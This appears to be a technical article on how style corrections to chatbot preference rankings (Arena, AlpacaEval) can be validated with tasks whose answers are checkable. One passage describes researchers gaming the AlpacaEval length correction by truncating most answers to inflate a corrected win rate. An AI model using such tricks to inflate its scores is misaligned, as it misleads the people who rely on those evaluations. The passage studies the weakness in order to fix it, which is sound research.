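# Using tasks with checkable answers to validate style-corrected preference scores

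## Preference scores, style correction and the problem of checking them

A preference score ranks a chatbot by how often its answers win against those of other chatbots. Two chatbots answer the same prompt, and either a person, called a voter, or a language model, called a judge, picks the better answer.

Voters and judges tend to prefer long, well-formatted answers, so a model can rise in a ranking by writing more and adding headings and bullet points, even if its answers are no more correct. Statistical corrections estimate how much of a model's success came from length and formatting and subtract that part, which leaves a style-corrected score. Showing that they subtract the right amount is harder. The usual evidence is that the corrected score agrees better with another preference score, but that score may have the same bias. Checkable tasks provide more independent evidence because anyone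 can mark the answers right or wrong without relying on preference. Examples include solving a mathematics problem with a known result and writing a program that must pass tests.

### From choices to scores

The best-known collection of votes belongs to Arena, a website that began as a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It went by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena before Arena settled on the present one. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first developed for paired-comparison experiments. Each model has one score, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores a and b:

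P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

When the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. The difference a − b is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, or the log-odds.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats a third model, C, in 75 of 100. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so A's score should be 0.405 above B's. B's odds against C are 3, so B's score should be 1.099 above C's. Adding the two gaps puts A 1.504 above C. That corresponds to odds of 4.5 and a predicted win rate of 82%, even though no votes compared A and C directly. On the Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, A's lead over B is about 70 points.

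In real votes, A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may still beat A, so Arena uses logistic regression to find the scores that best fit all the votes. Each vote is a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and zero for every other model, and the outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The regression picks the scores that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. Only differences between scores have meaning, so someone has to choose a reference point for the scale. In an analysis of its votes, LMArena (2025) fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points.

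The formula does not include the reason for a vote, so A's score rises by the same amount whether A wins because its answers are correct or because they are longer.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published a correction in a post that opened with two puzzles. GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and the Claude models ranked lower than people who used them expected. The remedy in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* was to keep the Bradley–Terry regression and add four terms to it:

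log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z's describe how the two answers differ in length (in tokens, the word fragments that language models process) and in the number of headers, bold elements and lists. Each γ is a style coefficient, the estimated effect of one of these differences on the log-odds of winning. Fitting the γ's and the model scores together on all the votes gives the style-corrected scores, a and b.

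For each z, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalised the result so that the coefficients are comparable. The division makes the measure proportional. A gap of 20 tokens gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. Between two equally strong models, an advantage of one normalised unit in length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28, so the longer answer wins about 56% of the time. In the earlier example of models A and B, if A's answers had that advantage in all 100 contests, length would account for 0.249 of A's 0.405 lead. The corrected lead would be 0.156, equivalent to a win rate of 54% instead of 60%.

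LMSYS ran the correction three ways, controlling for length alone, for the formatting features alone, and for both. Some models' ranks on the overall leaderboard changed as follows.

| Model | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
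| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These shifts are large, and they depend on which features are controlled for: Claude 3 Opus ranks 14th, 8th or 10th depending on the choice. Each coefficient also depends on which others are in the regression. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 with formatting features alone but fell to 0.031 when length was added, presumably because longer answers also tend to contain more lists. LMSYS acknowledged that what counts as a confounder, a nuisance factor to remove, is partly a matter of interpretation. It also warned that its analysis was observational, and that some things, such as a worked chain of reasoning, may make an answer both longer and better. The post compared the new ranking with the old one but not with any measure of quality from outside the votes.

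### What Arena has added since

In April 2025 the same team extended style correction to tone in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The team counted the emojis in each answer and used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort the answers into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". It then added both measures to the regression alongside length and formatting. Length still had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a negative one −0.043, while the emoji count had almost no effect of its own (−0.004). Very positive answers beat neutral ones in about 64% of direct comparisons, though this figure doesn't adjust for which models tend to write very positive answers. Under the new correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick lost places in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 gained some.

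LMArena said it would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, has no entry for sentiment control up to late October 2026. The data LMArena released with its votes from April to July 2025 include only token and formatting counts for style control.

Arena currently publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but publishes only one version of its web development, image and video rankings. In August 2025, it switched the default for search back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry score after noticing that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. The announcement implies that the style-controlled score had been the default for search until then and remains the default for text.

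Arena has also used this method to correct for biases unrelated to style. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its one-model chat sessions into contests between two models. In the resulting votes, it found that voters favoured the model on the left, and that they favoured models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. Other operators correct for style too. The method in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, for example, includes a style-control step.

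### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Language-model judges are cheaper than human voters, but developers can exploit the judges' biases more easily. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, has a fixed set of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) both answer each instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

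Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much verbosity could change a model's win rate. They compared the baseline model with its own ordinary answers, against which its win rate is 50% by definition. The rate rose to 64.3% when they told the model to answer in as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It starts from a logistic regression with three parts:

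log-odds that the model beats the baseline = (θₘ − θ₀) + φₘ · tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ₀) · dₓ

Here m is the tested model, 0 is the baseline and x is the instruction. The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models. The second is the effect of length, where Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and σ is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so extra words matter less when one answer is already much longer than the other. The third term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

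After fitting the regression, one sets the length part to zero, computes the probability of a win for each instruction and averages the results. For example, if the first and third parts add up to −0.4 for an instruction, and the length part is −0.6 because the model wrote a short answer, the log-odds are −1.0 and the predicted chance of winning is 27%. Setting the length part to zero raises the log-odds to −0.4 and the chance to 40%.

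Arena estimates one set of style coefficients for all models, whereas the AlpacaEval correction fits a separate length coefficient φₘ for each model. Fitting models separately keeps old scores unchanged when a new model is added, but it also makes the correction possible to game. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Without a penalty on large values of φₘ, the regression attributed the resulting losses to short length and raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

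Among ordinary models, the correction mostly helped those with short answers. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained 20 places. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost 8 places. The scores also became steadier, with the baseline model's win rate now ranging from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed instructions.

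### Why agreement between preference scores is weak evidence

A steadier score isn't necessarily more accurate, since a score that ignored the answers would be perfectly steady. To test accuracy, Dubois and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between their ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. Across 38 models, it was 0.94 for the raw win rates and 0.98 for the length-controlled ones. The improvement falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Of two simpler corrections, averaging separately over longer and shorter answers reached 0.95, and dividing the win rate by a function of length reached 0.96.

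The problem with this comparison is that Dubois and colleagues checked their corrected score against Arena's uncorrected one, as style control did not exist yet. Five months later, LMSYS reported that length had a marked effect on Arena's votes. Dubois and colleagues had partly expected this. They called Arena a "silver standard" and noted that internet users may focus on surface features at the expense of qualities that are harder to judge, such as factual accuracy.

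In an invented example of what can go wrong, three models differ in quality and in how much extra text they write. The judge rewards length heavily, and the voters reward it a little.

| Model | Quality | Extra length | Judge's score (quality + 2 × length) | Voters' score (quality + 0.5 × length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Z | 2.0 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

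The judge ranks the models Z, Y, X and the voters rank them Y, X, Z, so the Spearman correlation is −0.5. A perfect correction of the judge would recover the order of quality, X, Y, Z, and raise the correlation to 0.5. A correction that removed only three-quarters of the judge's length bias would reproduce the voters' order and raise the correlation to 1. Choosing the correction that correlates best with the voters would therefore leave part of the bias in place.

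This doesn't mean that length-controlled AlpacaEval is wrong. In the invented case, the perfect correction also improves the correlation, and the real rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is what we would expect if the judge had a strong length bias and the voters had a weaker one. Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap substitute for human votes, so agreement with those votes is a fair test, even if the votes are biased. But people commonly treat a style-corrected score as an estimate of how good the answers are apart from their style, and agreement with voters who are swayed by style can't show that this estimate is accurate.

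Repeating the comparison against Arena's style-corrected ranking would not be enough either, because that ranking comes from the same kind of regression and also assumes that anything correlated with length is a matter of style. If longer answers are often better, both corrections would penalise good models for writing them, and the two sets of results would still agree.

### Tasks with checkable answers

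One way to avoid this circularity is to use a measure that doesn't involve preferences. LMArena's post on sentiment includes a suitable math prompt, which asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The answer is one, because each brother's two sisters are Sally and one other girl. The reply printed in the post multiplied two sisters by three brothers, added Sally and got seven. It also began by telling the user that part of the question was unnecessary, and LMArena included it as an example of a negative tone. A voter might reject the reply for its tone or accept it for its confident step-by-step layout, but comparing its final number with 1 shows that it is wrong either way.

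Code can be checked in a similar way. Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one. A grader can run each submitted function on a few inputs. For the list 4, 1, 4, 3 it must return 3, and for 5, 5 it must return None. A common mistake is to sort the list and take the second number from the end, which gives 4 in the first case and 5 in the second. The test results don't depend on style, so a function with this mistake fails even if the answer includes headings, comments and a paragraph about efficiency, while three bare lines of correct code pass.

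The grader is the procedure that marks an answer right or wrong, which in these examples is a comparison of numbers or a set of tests. If a style correction removes bias and leaves quality alone, the corrected score should favour the more accurate models on prompts like these more reliably than the raw score does. If the correction removes real quality instead, the corrected score should do so less reliably. Either result is possible, and the grader's marks do not depend on what voters or judges like.

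Two questions remain. The first is whether the corrected score follows correctness on prompts where correctness is known. The second is whether, if it does, that is a reason to trust the correction on other prompts, such as requests for advice or a story. Dubois and colleagues pointed out that evaluation is simple and trustworthy on tasks with fixed answers, but that the same methods cannot be applied to open-ended instructions, which is why people turned to preference scores. Arena's experience with search is a reason for caution about the second question, because style affected votes there differently enough that Arena stopped applying the correction by default.

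## Why votes alone cannot show that a correction is right

Someone who calls a style-corrected score accurate may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Voters or judges choose the correct answer | Their choices between two answers of which exactly one is correct |
| The corrected ranking matches the accuracy ranking | Each model's share of correct answers on checkable tasks |
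| The style coefficient has the right size | Choices between versions of an answer that differ only in style |

Voters can often be wrong about single answers and still produce a good ranking. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the better piece in only 66.9% of comparisons. But when Yang and colleagues pooled the comparisons for each of the 30 tasks with a Bradley–Terry model, the resulting rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. Pooling votes cancels out mistakes that differ from one voter to the next, but not a bias that most voters share, such as a liking for long answers. If that bias makes the ranking wrong, collecting more votes makes the ranking more precise without correcting it.

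A ranking can also be right when the style coefficient is wrong. Suppose model A leads model B by 1.0 in the raw scores, and its answers are half a unit longer on average. If the true coefficient is 0.2, the corrected lead should be 0.9. An estimate of 0.8, four times the true value, gives a lead of 0.6, and A still comes first. Conversely, a correct coefficient doesn't guarantee that the ranking matches the models' order by accuracy, because votes also reflect tone, clarity and other qualities besides accuracy.

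### Length as a distraction and length as quality

How large the coefficient should be depends on why longer answers win. Suppose two chatbots solve the same probability problem, and one writes a longer solution. The token count measures the extra length but not what it contributes. If the chatbot restates the question and adds a summary, the extra length is a distraction, and a fair score would ignore it. If it writes out each step, the extra length may come with real quality. Working through the steps makes the model more likely to reach the right result, so length is a sign of quality. The steps also let the reader check the solution, so length is partly what makes the answer good.

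This difficulty underlies LMSYS's caveat about worked reasoning. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who wrote the LMSYS post on style control, planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. Dubois and colleagues instead assumed that length was an "undesirable mediator", meaning that the choice of model affects the judge's preference through length, but the score should exclude that effect.

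In 99.3% of the legal comparisons, the better piece of work was also the longer one, so a lawyer who looked only at length would have picked the better piece almost every time. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker piece to be longer than the better one. Twelve of the original lawyers then repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons. The better piece had won 70.3% of these the first time, but it won only 43.7% after the rewrite.

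Yang and colleagues divided the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a remainder Q, assuming that the rewriting reversed L and left Q alone:

70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the original advantage is associated with length. Yang and colleagues warned that L does not measure bias. The longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, and writing to a target length may have changed their quality in other ways. The experiment shows that the lawyers' choices depended heavily on length or on something that came with it, but it does not show whether those choices were wrong.

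### When every answer has its own quality

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied a setting in which votes contain no information at all about the style coefficient. A language-model judge compares answers from a fixed pool, and the aim is to rank the answers themselves, not the models that wrote them. Each answer i has an unknown quality qᵢ and a style value xᵢ, which is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. When the judge sees answer i first and answer j second, the model of its choice is:

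log-odds that the judge prefers i = (qᵢ − qⱼ) + γ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

Here γ is the style coefficient and κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first.

Now pick any number δ, add δxᵢ to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from the style coefficient. The log-odds become:

(qᵢ + δxᵢ) − (qⱼ + δxⱼ) + (γ − δ)(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

= (qᵢ − qⱼ) + δ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + γ(xᵢ − xⱼ) − δ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

= (qᵢ − qⱼ) + γ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

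The two δ terms cancel, so the predicted choice stays the same for every pair of answers, however many times the judge compares them.

The change can still reorder the answers. Take an elaborate answer P and two terse answers, Q and R, and ignore position.

| | Quality of P | Quality of Q | Quality of R | γ | Log-odds, P over Q | Log-odds, P over R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration is a distraction | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
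| Elaboration goes with quality | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

R is the best answer in the first row and P is the best in the second, yet both rows predict that P beats Q 73% of the time and beats R 62% of the time. The judge's choices determine only the sum qᵢ + γxᵢ, up to a constant shared by all answers. Xu and colleagues call this sum apparent quality.

The same problem appears in the regression's data table. Each answer has its own column of +1s and −1s, like each model in Arena's regression, and the style column contains xᵢ − xⱼ. The style column adds no information because it equals the sum of the answer columns, each multiplied by that answer's style value. With 30 answers, the table has 32 columns (one per answer, plus style and position), but Xu and colleagues confirmed that only 30 are independent. One column is redundant because adding the same amount to every quality does not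 change the predictions, as in any Bradley–Terry model. The other is redundant because changes in the qualities can offset a change in the style coefficient.

Xu and colleagues then measured how much information about γ real judges' choices contain. They fixed γ at a series of values, refitted everything else each time and recorded the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model explains the choices. Log-likelihood is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat means that the choices are about 2.7 times as probable under one value of γ as under another. If the choices contained any information about γ, some values would fit better than others. In all 48 pools, which came from four judges, the log-likelihood differed by 0.0000 nats between values of γ, to four decimal places. This was true even of the largest pools, which had 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest.

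Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is not new. Statisticians have long known that if every unit in a study has its own free effect, those effects absorb any fixed property of the units. Xu and colleagues object that people who correct judges for style report the coefficient as if they had measured it.

### What the prior decides

A program can still print a style coefficient in this setting, because it usually includes a prior, an assumption about which parameter values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Xu and colleagues used a common choice, normal distributions centred on zero for the qualities and the coefficient. If the judge's choices have fixed the apparent qualities u, the estimate is:

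γ̂ = λN · Cov(u, x) / (λN · Var(x) + 1/τ²)

N is the number of answers, λ is how strongly the prior pulls the qualities toward each other, and τ is how far it allows the coefficient to be from zero. The covariance between apparent quality and style is the important term, and the estimated bias grows with it.

For example, suppose two elaborate answers have apparent qualities of 2 and 1, and two terse answers have 1 and 0. The covariance and the variance are both 0.25. With λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1, the main settings in the paper, the estimate is 1/1.1, or 0.91. The elaborate answers average one point higher, and the correction treats 0.91 of that point as bias. If those answers really were a point better, the estimate would be the same. The prior favours the bias reading because it assigns a higher probability to one sizeable coefficient than to a set of qualities that all rise with elaboration.

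In effect, the prior assumes that quality and style are unrelated. Making τ smaller shifts more of the elaborate answers' advantage from bias to quality without testing that assumption. Choosing τ from the data doesn't test it either, since the model fits the judge's choices equally well however the advantage is divided. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues made the assumption true by assigning elaboration almost independently of the number of true statements in an answer. There, the correction improved the rankings of judges that strongly favored elaboration. It did harm on two existing datasets in which longer answers also had higher reference ratings.

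### Why Arena can estimate a coefficient

Arena ranks models, not single answers, and this removes the exact problem that Xu and colleagues describe. Each model has one score, but its answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. When models A and B meet many times, the difference between their scores stays the same while the difference in length varies. Changing the scores cannot reproduce the effect of that variation, so the votes determine a style coefficient.

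The coefficient measures how much length itself influences votes only if the variation in length is unrelated to which answer is better. Suppose A and B are compared in 200 battles on checkable tasks, and their answers are equally long in 100 of them. In the other 100, A writes out its reasoning, which makes its answer one unit longer. The voters don't care about length. They choose the correct answer when only one is correct and otherwise choose at random.

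| | Only A correct | Only B correct | Both correct or both wrong | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| A longer by one unit | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30 + 30 = 60 |

A's odds of winning are 1 when the lengths are equal and 1.5 when A's answer is longer, so the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.405, the natural logarithm of 1.5. It gives the models equal corrected scores because each wins half the votes when their answers are equally long. But A alone was correct 50 times and B alone 30 times. The raw score puts A, the more accurate model, ahead because it won 110 of 200 votes, and the correction removes that lead.

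The regression can also underestimate how much voters like length. If a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, its long answers will tend to be its worst. If an extra unit of length comes with an improvement in the answer worth ρ in log-odds, the regression estimates roughly γ + ρ, where γ is the effect of style. The votes alone can't separate the two. The AlpacaEval correction depends on a similar assumption, since it estimates each model's length coefficient from differences between instructions.

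Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026) met this difficulty in votes from Compar:IA, the French government's counterpart to Arena. They fitted a regression with formatting, length and several measures of language to 127,092 votes on 116 models. When they left out the models' scores, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 29.1% higher odds of winning. Adding the scores reduced this to 11.0%, since models that use a lot of bold text also tend to win more. The scores account for stable differences between models, but not for differences in quality between one model's answers.

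Length was much more strongly associated with winning among short answers (44.6% higher odds per standard deviation) than among long ones (6.3%). This could be because short answers leave out things that users need and extra length supplies them, or because length impresses voters only up to a point, and the votes alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The size of the changes that a correction makes also cannot show that it is right. Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.98 between the change in a model's score and how heavily the model formats its answers. A correction for formatting should produce this correlation whether formatting is a distraction or part of quality.

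A sensible-looking new ranking is not enough to show that the correction is right either. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. This would reassure anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model, but that belief comes from outside the votes. The same correction also lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th while leaving the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 4th.

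Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings from their own analysis with outside measures. Correcting for formatting slightly raised the correlation with all four of the LMArena rankings they used and slightly lowered it with all seven capability benchmarks, though none of these differences was statistically clear. They concluded that separating bias from quality would take an experiment that varies the presentation of an answer while keeping its content the same.

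### Showing the same content in two versions

Researchers already do something similar for position bias. In the model that Xu and colleagues used, the log-odds that the judge prefers the first answer are (qᵢ − qⱼ) + γ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ when i comes first, where κ is the position bias. When j comes first, both differences change sign but κ does not, so adding the two log-odds leaves 2κ. *BayesJudge* (2026), a method for evaluating human and model judgements, proves the same point and shows that position bias and real preference cannot be separated with only one order. *OSCAR* (2026), a correction for position effects in AI rankings, relies on the general principle that separating quality from bias requires comparisons in which they have different effects.

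Swapping two answers leaves their text untouched, but changing their length does not. Xu and colleagues got round this by constructing the answers themselves. Each answer was an overview of the Moon made up of six statements from a bank of true and false ones. The terse version simply listed the statements, and the elaborate version added an authoritative-sounding clause to each one without adding any facts. Since the two versions have the same content, they share a single quality q. When the judge compares them, the qualities cancel:

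elaborate version first: log-odds that the judge prefers the first answer = γ + κ

terse version first: log-odds that the judge prefers the first answer = −γ + κ

The style coefficient, γ, is half the difference between these two numbers. If a judge chose the elaborate version 80% of the time when it came first and 65% of the time when it came second, the log-odds of choosing whichever version came first would be 1.39 and −0.62. γ would then be 1.0 and the position bias 0.38.

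The trade between quality and style no longer works here, because it would have to raise the elaborate version's quality by δ without changing the terse version's. Both versions have the same quality, so this is possible only if δ is zero.

To see how much difference this makes, Xu and colleagues collected choices from four judges and analysed these choices in two ways. One analysis gave every version its own quality, and the other gave the two versions of each answer the same quality. The table shows how much the fit varied, in nats, as γ ranged from one unit below its estimate to one unit above.

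| Number of contents, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quality for each version | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Shared quality for both versions | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

A difference of 172.7 nats means that the choices are about 10⁷⁵ times as probable under the best value of γ in that range as under the worst. The choices are identical in both rows, so all of this information comes from setting the two versions to be equally good in the regression. That is also an assumption, but the researchers had good reason to make it because they wrote the extra clauses to contain nothing of substance. A strong prior on quality can still pull the estimate towards zero. With a weak prior, the estimate was on average within 0.09 of the value estimated from the choices without any prior.

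The design measures how much one kind of elaboration affects one judge's choices. In a separate test with answers of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time but marked answers down when the extra length was obvious filler. A coefficient for elaboration therefore can't simply replace the coefficient for tokens in a correction like Arena's.

Real answers are also harder to rewrite than constructed ones. *RATE* (2024) measures how a single attribute, such as the sentiment of a text, affects a reward model, which is a model that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The method uses a language model to rewrite a text so that the attribute changes. In one check, the language model then changed the attribute back. The scores did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting must have altered other things too.

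Even a perfect estimate of γ does not show that q measures correctness, because q is whatever the judge prefers apart from style. One of the four judges, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, chose almost entirely by elaboration, preferring terse answers, and its coefficient in the paired design was among the easiest to estimate precisely. But in the main experiment, where each pool of 30 answers contained five with no false statements, its choices identified only 12% of those five, compared with 17% for random picking. Correcting for elaboration lowered the figure to 8%, because its choices reflected hardly any knowledge of the Moon that a correction could recover.

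Xu and colleagues could discover this only because they knew which statements were true. The paired design also doesn't show whether longer answers are more often correct when chatbots write normally, which determines ρ in Arena's regression. To find out, someone has to collect ordinary answers and mark them right or wrong.

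## Choosing tasks and grading the answers

An anchor set is a collection of graded answers, two per prompt, for testing a preference score. A pair is discriminative if exactly one of its answers is correct. The agreement rate is the share of discriminative pairs in which the voter or judge prefers the correct answer. Anyone who builds an anchor set has to choose a domain, a source of prompts, an answer format, a level of difficulty and a grader.

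### Choosing a domain

| Domain | What the grader checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known result | Whether the final result equals the reference answer | Gaps and errors in the reasoning |
| Code with tests | Whether the program gives the right output on chosen inputs | Readability, and behaviour on other inputs |
| Short factual questions | Whether the answer gives the same fact as the reference | False statements elsewhere in the answer |
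| Instructions with countable constraints | Whether the text has the required words or number of items | Whether the text is any good |

Qualities that the grader doesn't check can be good reasons to prefer an answer it marks wrong. Suppose two chatbots write the function described earlier, which returns the second-largest number in a list. One program passes every test but has deeply nested conditions and meaningless variable names. The other is short and clear but fails on the list 5, 5. A programmer may prefer the clear one because it needs only a one-line repair, but the grading counts that choice as wrong. If both programs pass, they get the same mark, even if one is unreadable.

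Grading a mathematics answer only by its final result gives full marks to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. Formal proofs avoid this problem, because a computer can check every step of a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, introduced a benchmark of 68 problems graded this way. Epoch AI had an AI system translate 18 of the problem statements into Lean and acknowledged that the translations might contain errors. A formal proof also looks nothing like a chat answer, so it is of little use for studying headings and bullet points.

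Countable constraints, such as never using the word "sorry" in an apology to a neighbour, are easy for a program to check, but many of them concern length and formatting. If a prompt asks for at least 300 words, an answer of 150 words is wrong because it is short. A correction that discounts length then takes away credit that an answer deserves for meeting the minimum. Such prompts make a correction look worse than it would on ordinary requests, so it is safer to leave them out or report them separately.

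The link between length and correctness also varies by domain. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 answers to each prompt from the same model and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. One baseline, "NaiveVerbosityModel", picks the longer answer, judging by its name. It chose the correct answer in 50% of mathematics pairs, 48% of pairs on each of two knowledge tests and 52% of instruction-following pairs, but in 31% of coding pairs.

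On those coding tasks, the longer program was usually the wrong one. If a judge prefers longer answers, a correction that weakens this preference will tend to raise the judge's agreement rate on these tasks, even if the correction goes too far. An anchor set of only such tasks would favour strong corrections, so it is better to include several domains and report each separately. However, the figures come from pairs of answers by the same model, and length may relate to correctness differently when the answers come from different models.

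### Benchmark questions and prompts from real chats

Benchmark questions come with reference answers or tests, and anyone can put the same questions to every model. But they don't look much like the requests that people send to chatbots. Checkable prompts from chat logs are closer to the requests that preference scores are based on. On a site like Arena, these prompts already have votes from people who didn't know that anyone would check the answers.

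Chat logs have no answer key, and much of their content is useless for this purpose. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena. More than 1,000 of the prompts were simple greetings, and 205 were versions of "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" If all 205 went into an anchor set, they would mostly measure how voters respond to one question. Duplicates should therefore be removed or counted as a single prompt.

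Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues kept 2,143 of 8,035 mathematics prompts after removing those without a definite answer and those on which their two graders disagreed. Prompts on which graders disagree are probably harder than average, so the remaining prompts may be easier than the original set. Requests that are only partly checkable, such as one for a travel plan within a fixed budget, belong in a separate test.

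Benchmark questions have reliable labels, so they can show whether preferences follow correctness. Filtered chat prompts can then show whether the result is similar on requests that users actually make. If the results differ, a sample of the chat answers needs checking by hand, because the cause may be either the different prompts or the less reliable grades.

### Turning multiple-choice questions into free-form ones

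Many well-known benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. If two models each reply with a single letter, such as "C", their answers have no headings or bold text and are equally short, so all four style differences in Arena's regression would be zero. The correction would have nothing to remove, and the test could not show whether it works.

Models can also get multiple-choice questions right without knowing the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

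To convert a question, one deletes the options, asks the model to answer in its own words and keeps the correct option as the reference. This works for "What is the capital of Australia?" but not for every question:

- "Which of these is the odd one out?" has no meaning without the options.
- "Name a cause of inflation" has several correct answers, and the reference contains only one.
- "When did the war begin?" may call for a year or an exact date, and only the options show which.

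Chandak and colleagues had people check questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without options. This removed more than half of the questions, leaving 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. It also shifted the mix towards science, technology and mathematics, where unique answers are more common. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) used the remaining questions, with the options removed, for two of its five benchmarks. It also dropped five tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, because they did not make sense without options.

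Multiple-choice questions become harder when converted to free-form. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models that Chandak and colleagues tested, with the best models reaching 60%, and the models' ranking also changed. A published multiple-choice score is therefore not a safe substitute for grading the free-form answers that voters or judges compare. Remeli and Hardt compared free-form preferences with multiple-choice accuracy, and noted that the difference in format could reduce agreement between the two rankings.

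### Choosing the difficulty

If every model answers a prompt correctly, or every model fails, there are no discriminative pairs. When model A is correct with probability a, model B is correct with probability b and their errors are independent:

P(discriminative pair) = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

| Accuracy of both models | Discriminative pairs | Pairs needed to find 1,000 discriminative ones |
|---|---|---|
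| 50% | 50% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 18% | about 5,600 |
| 98% | 3.9% | about 25,500 |

The formula is symmetric, so two models that succeed 2% of the time produce as few discriminative pairs as two that succeed 98% of the time.

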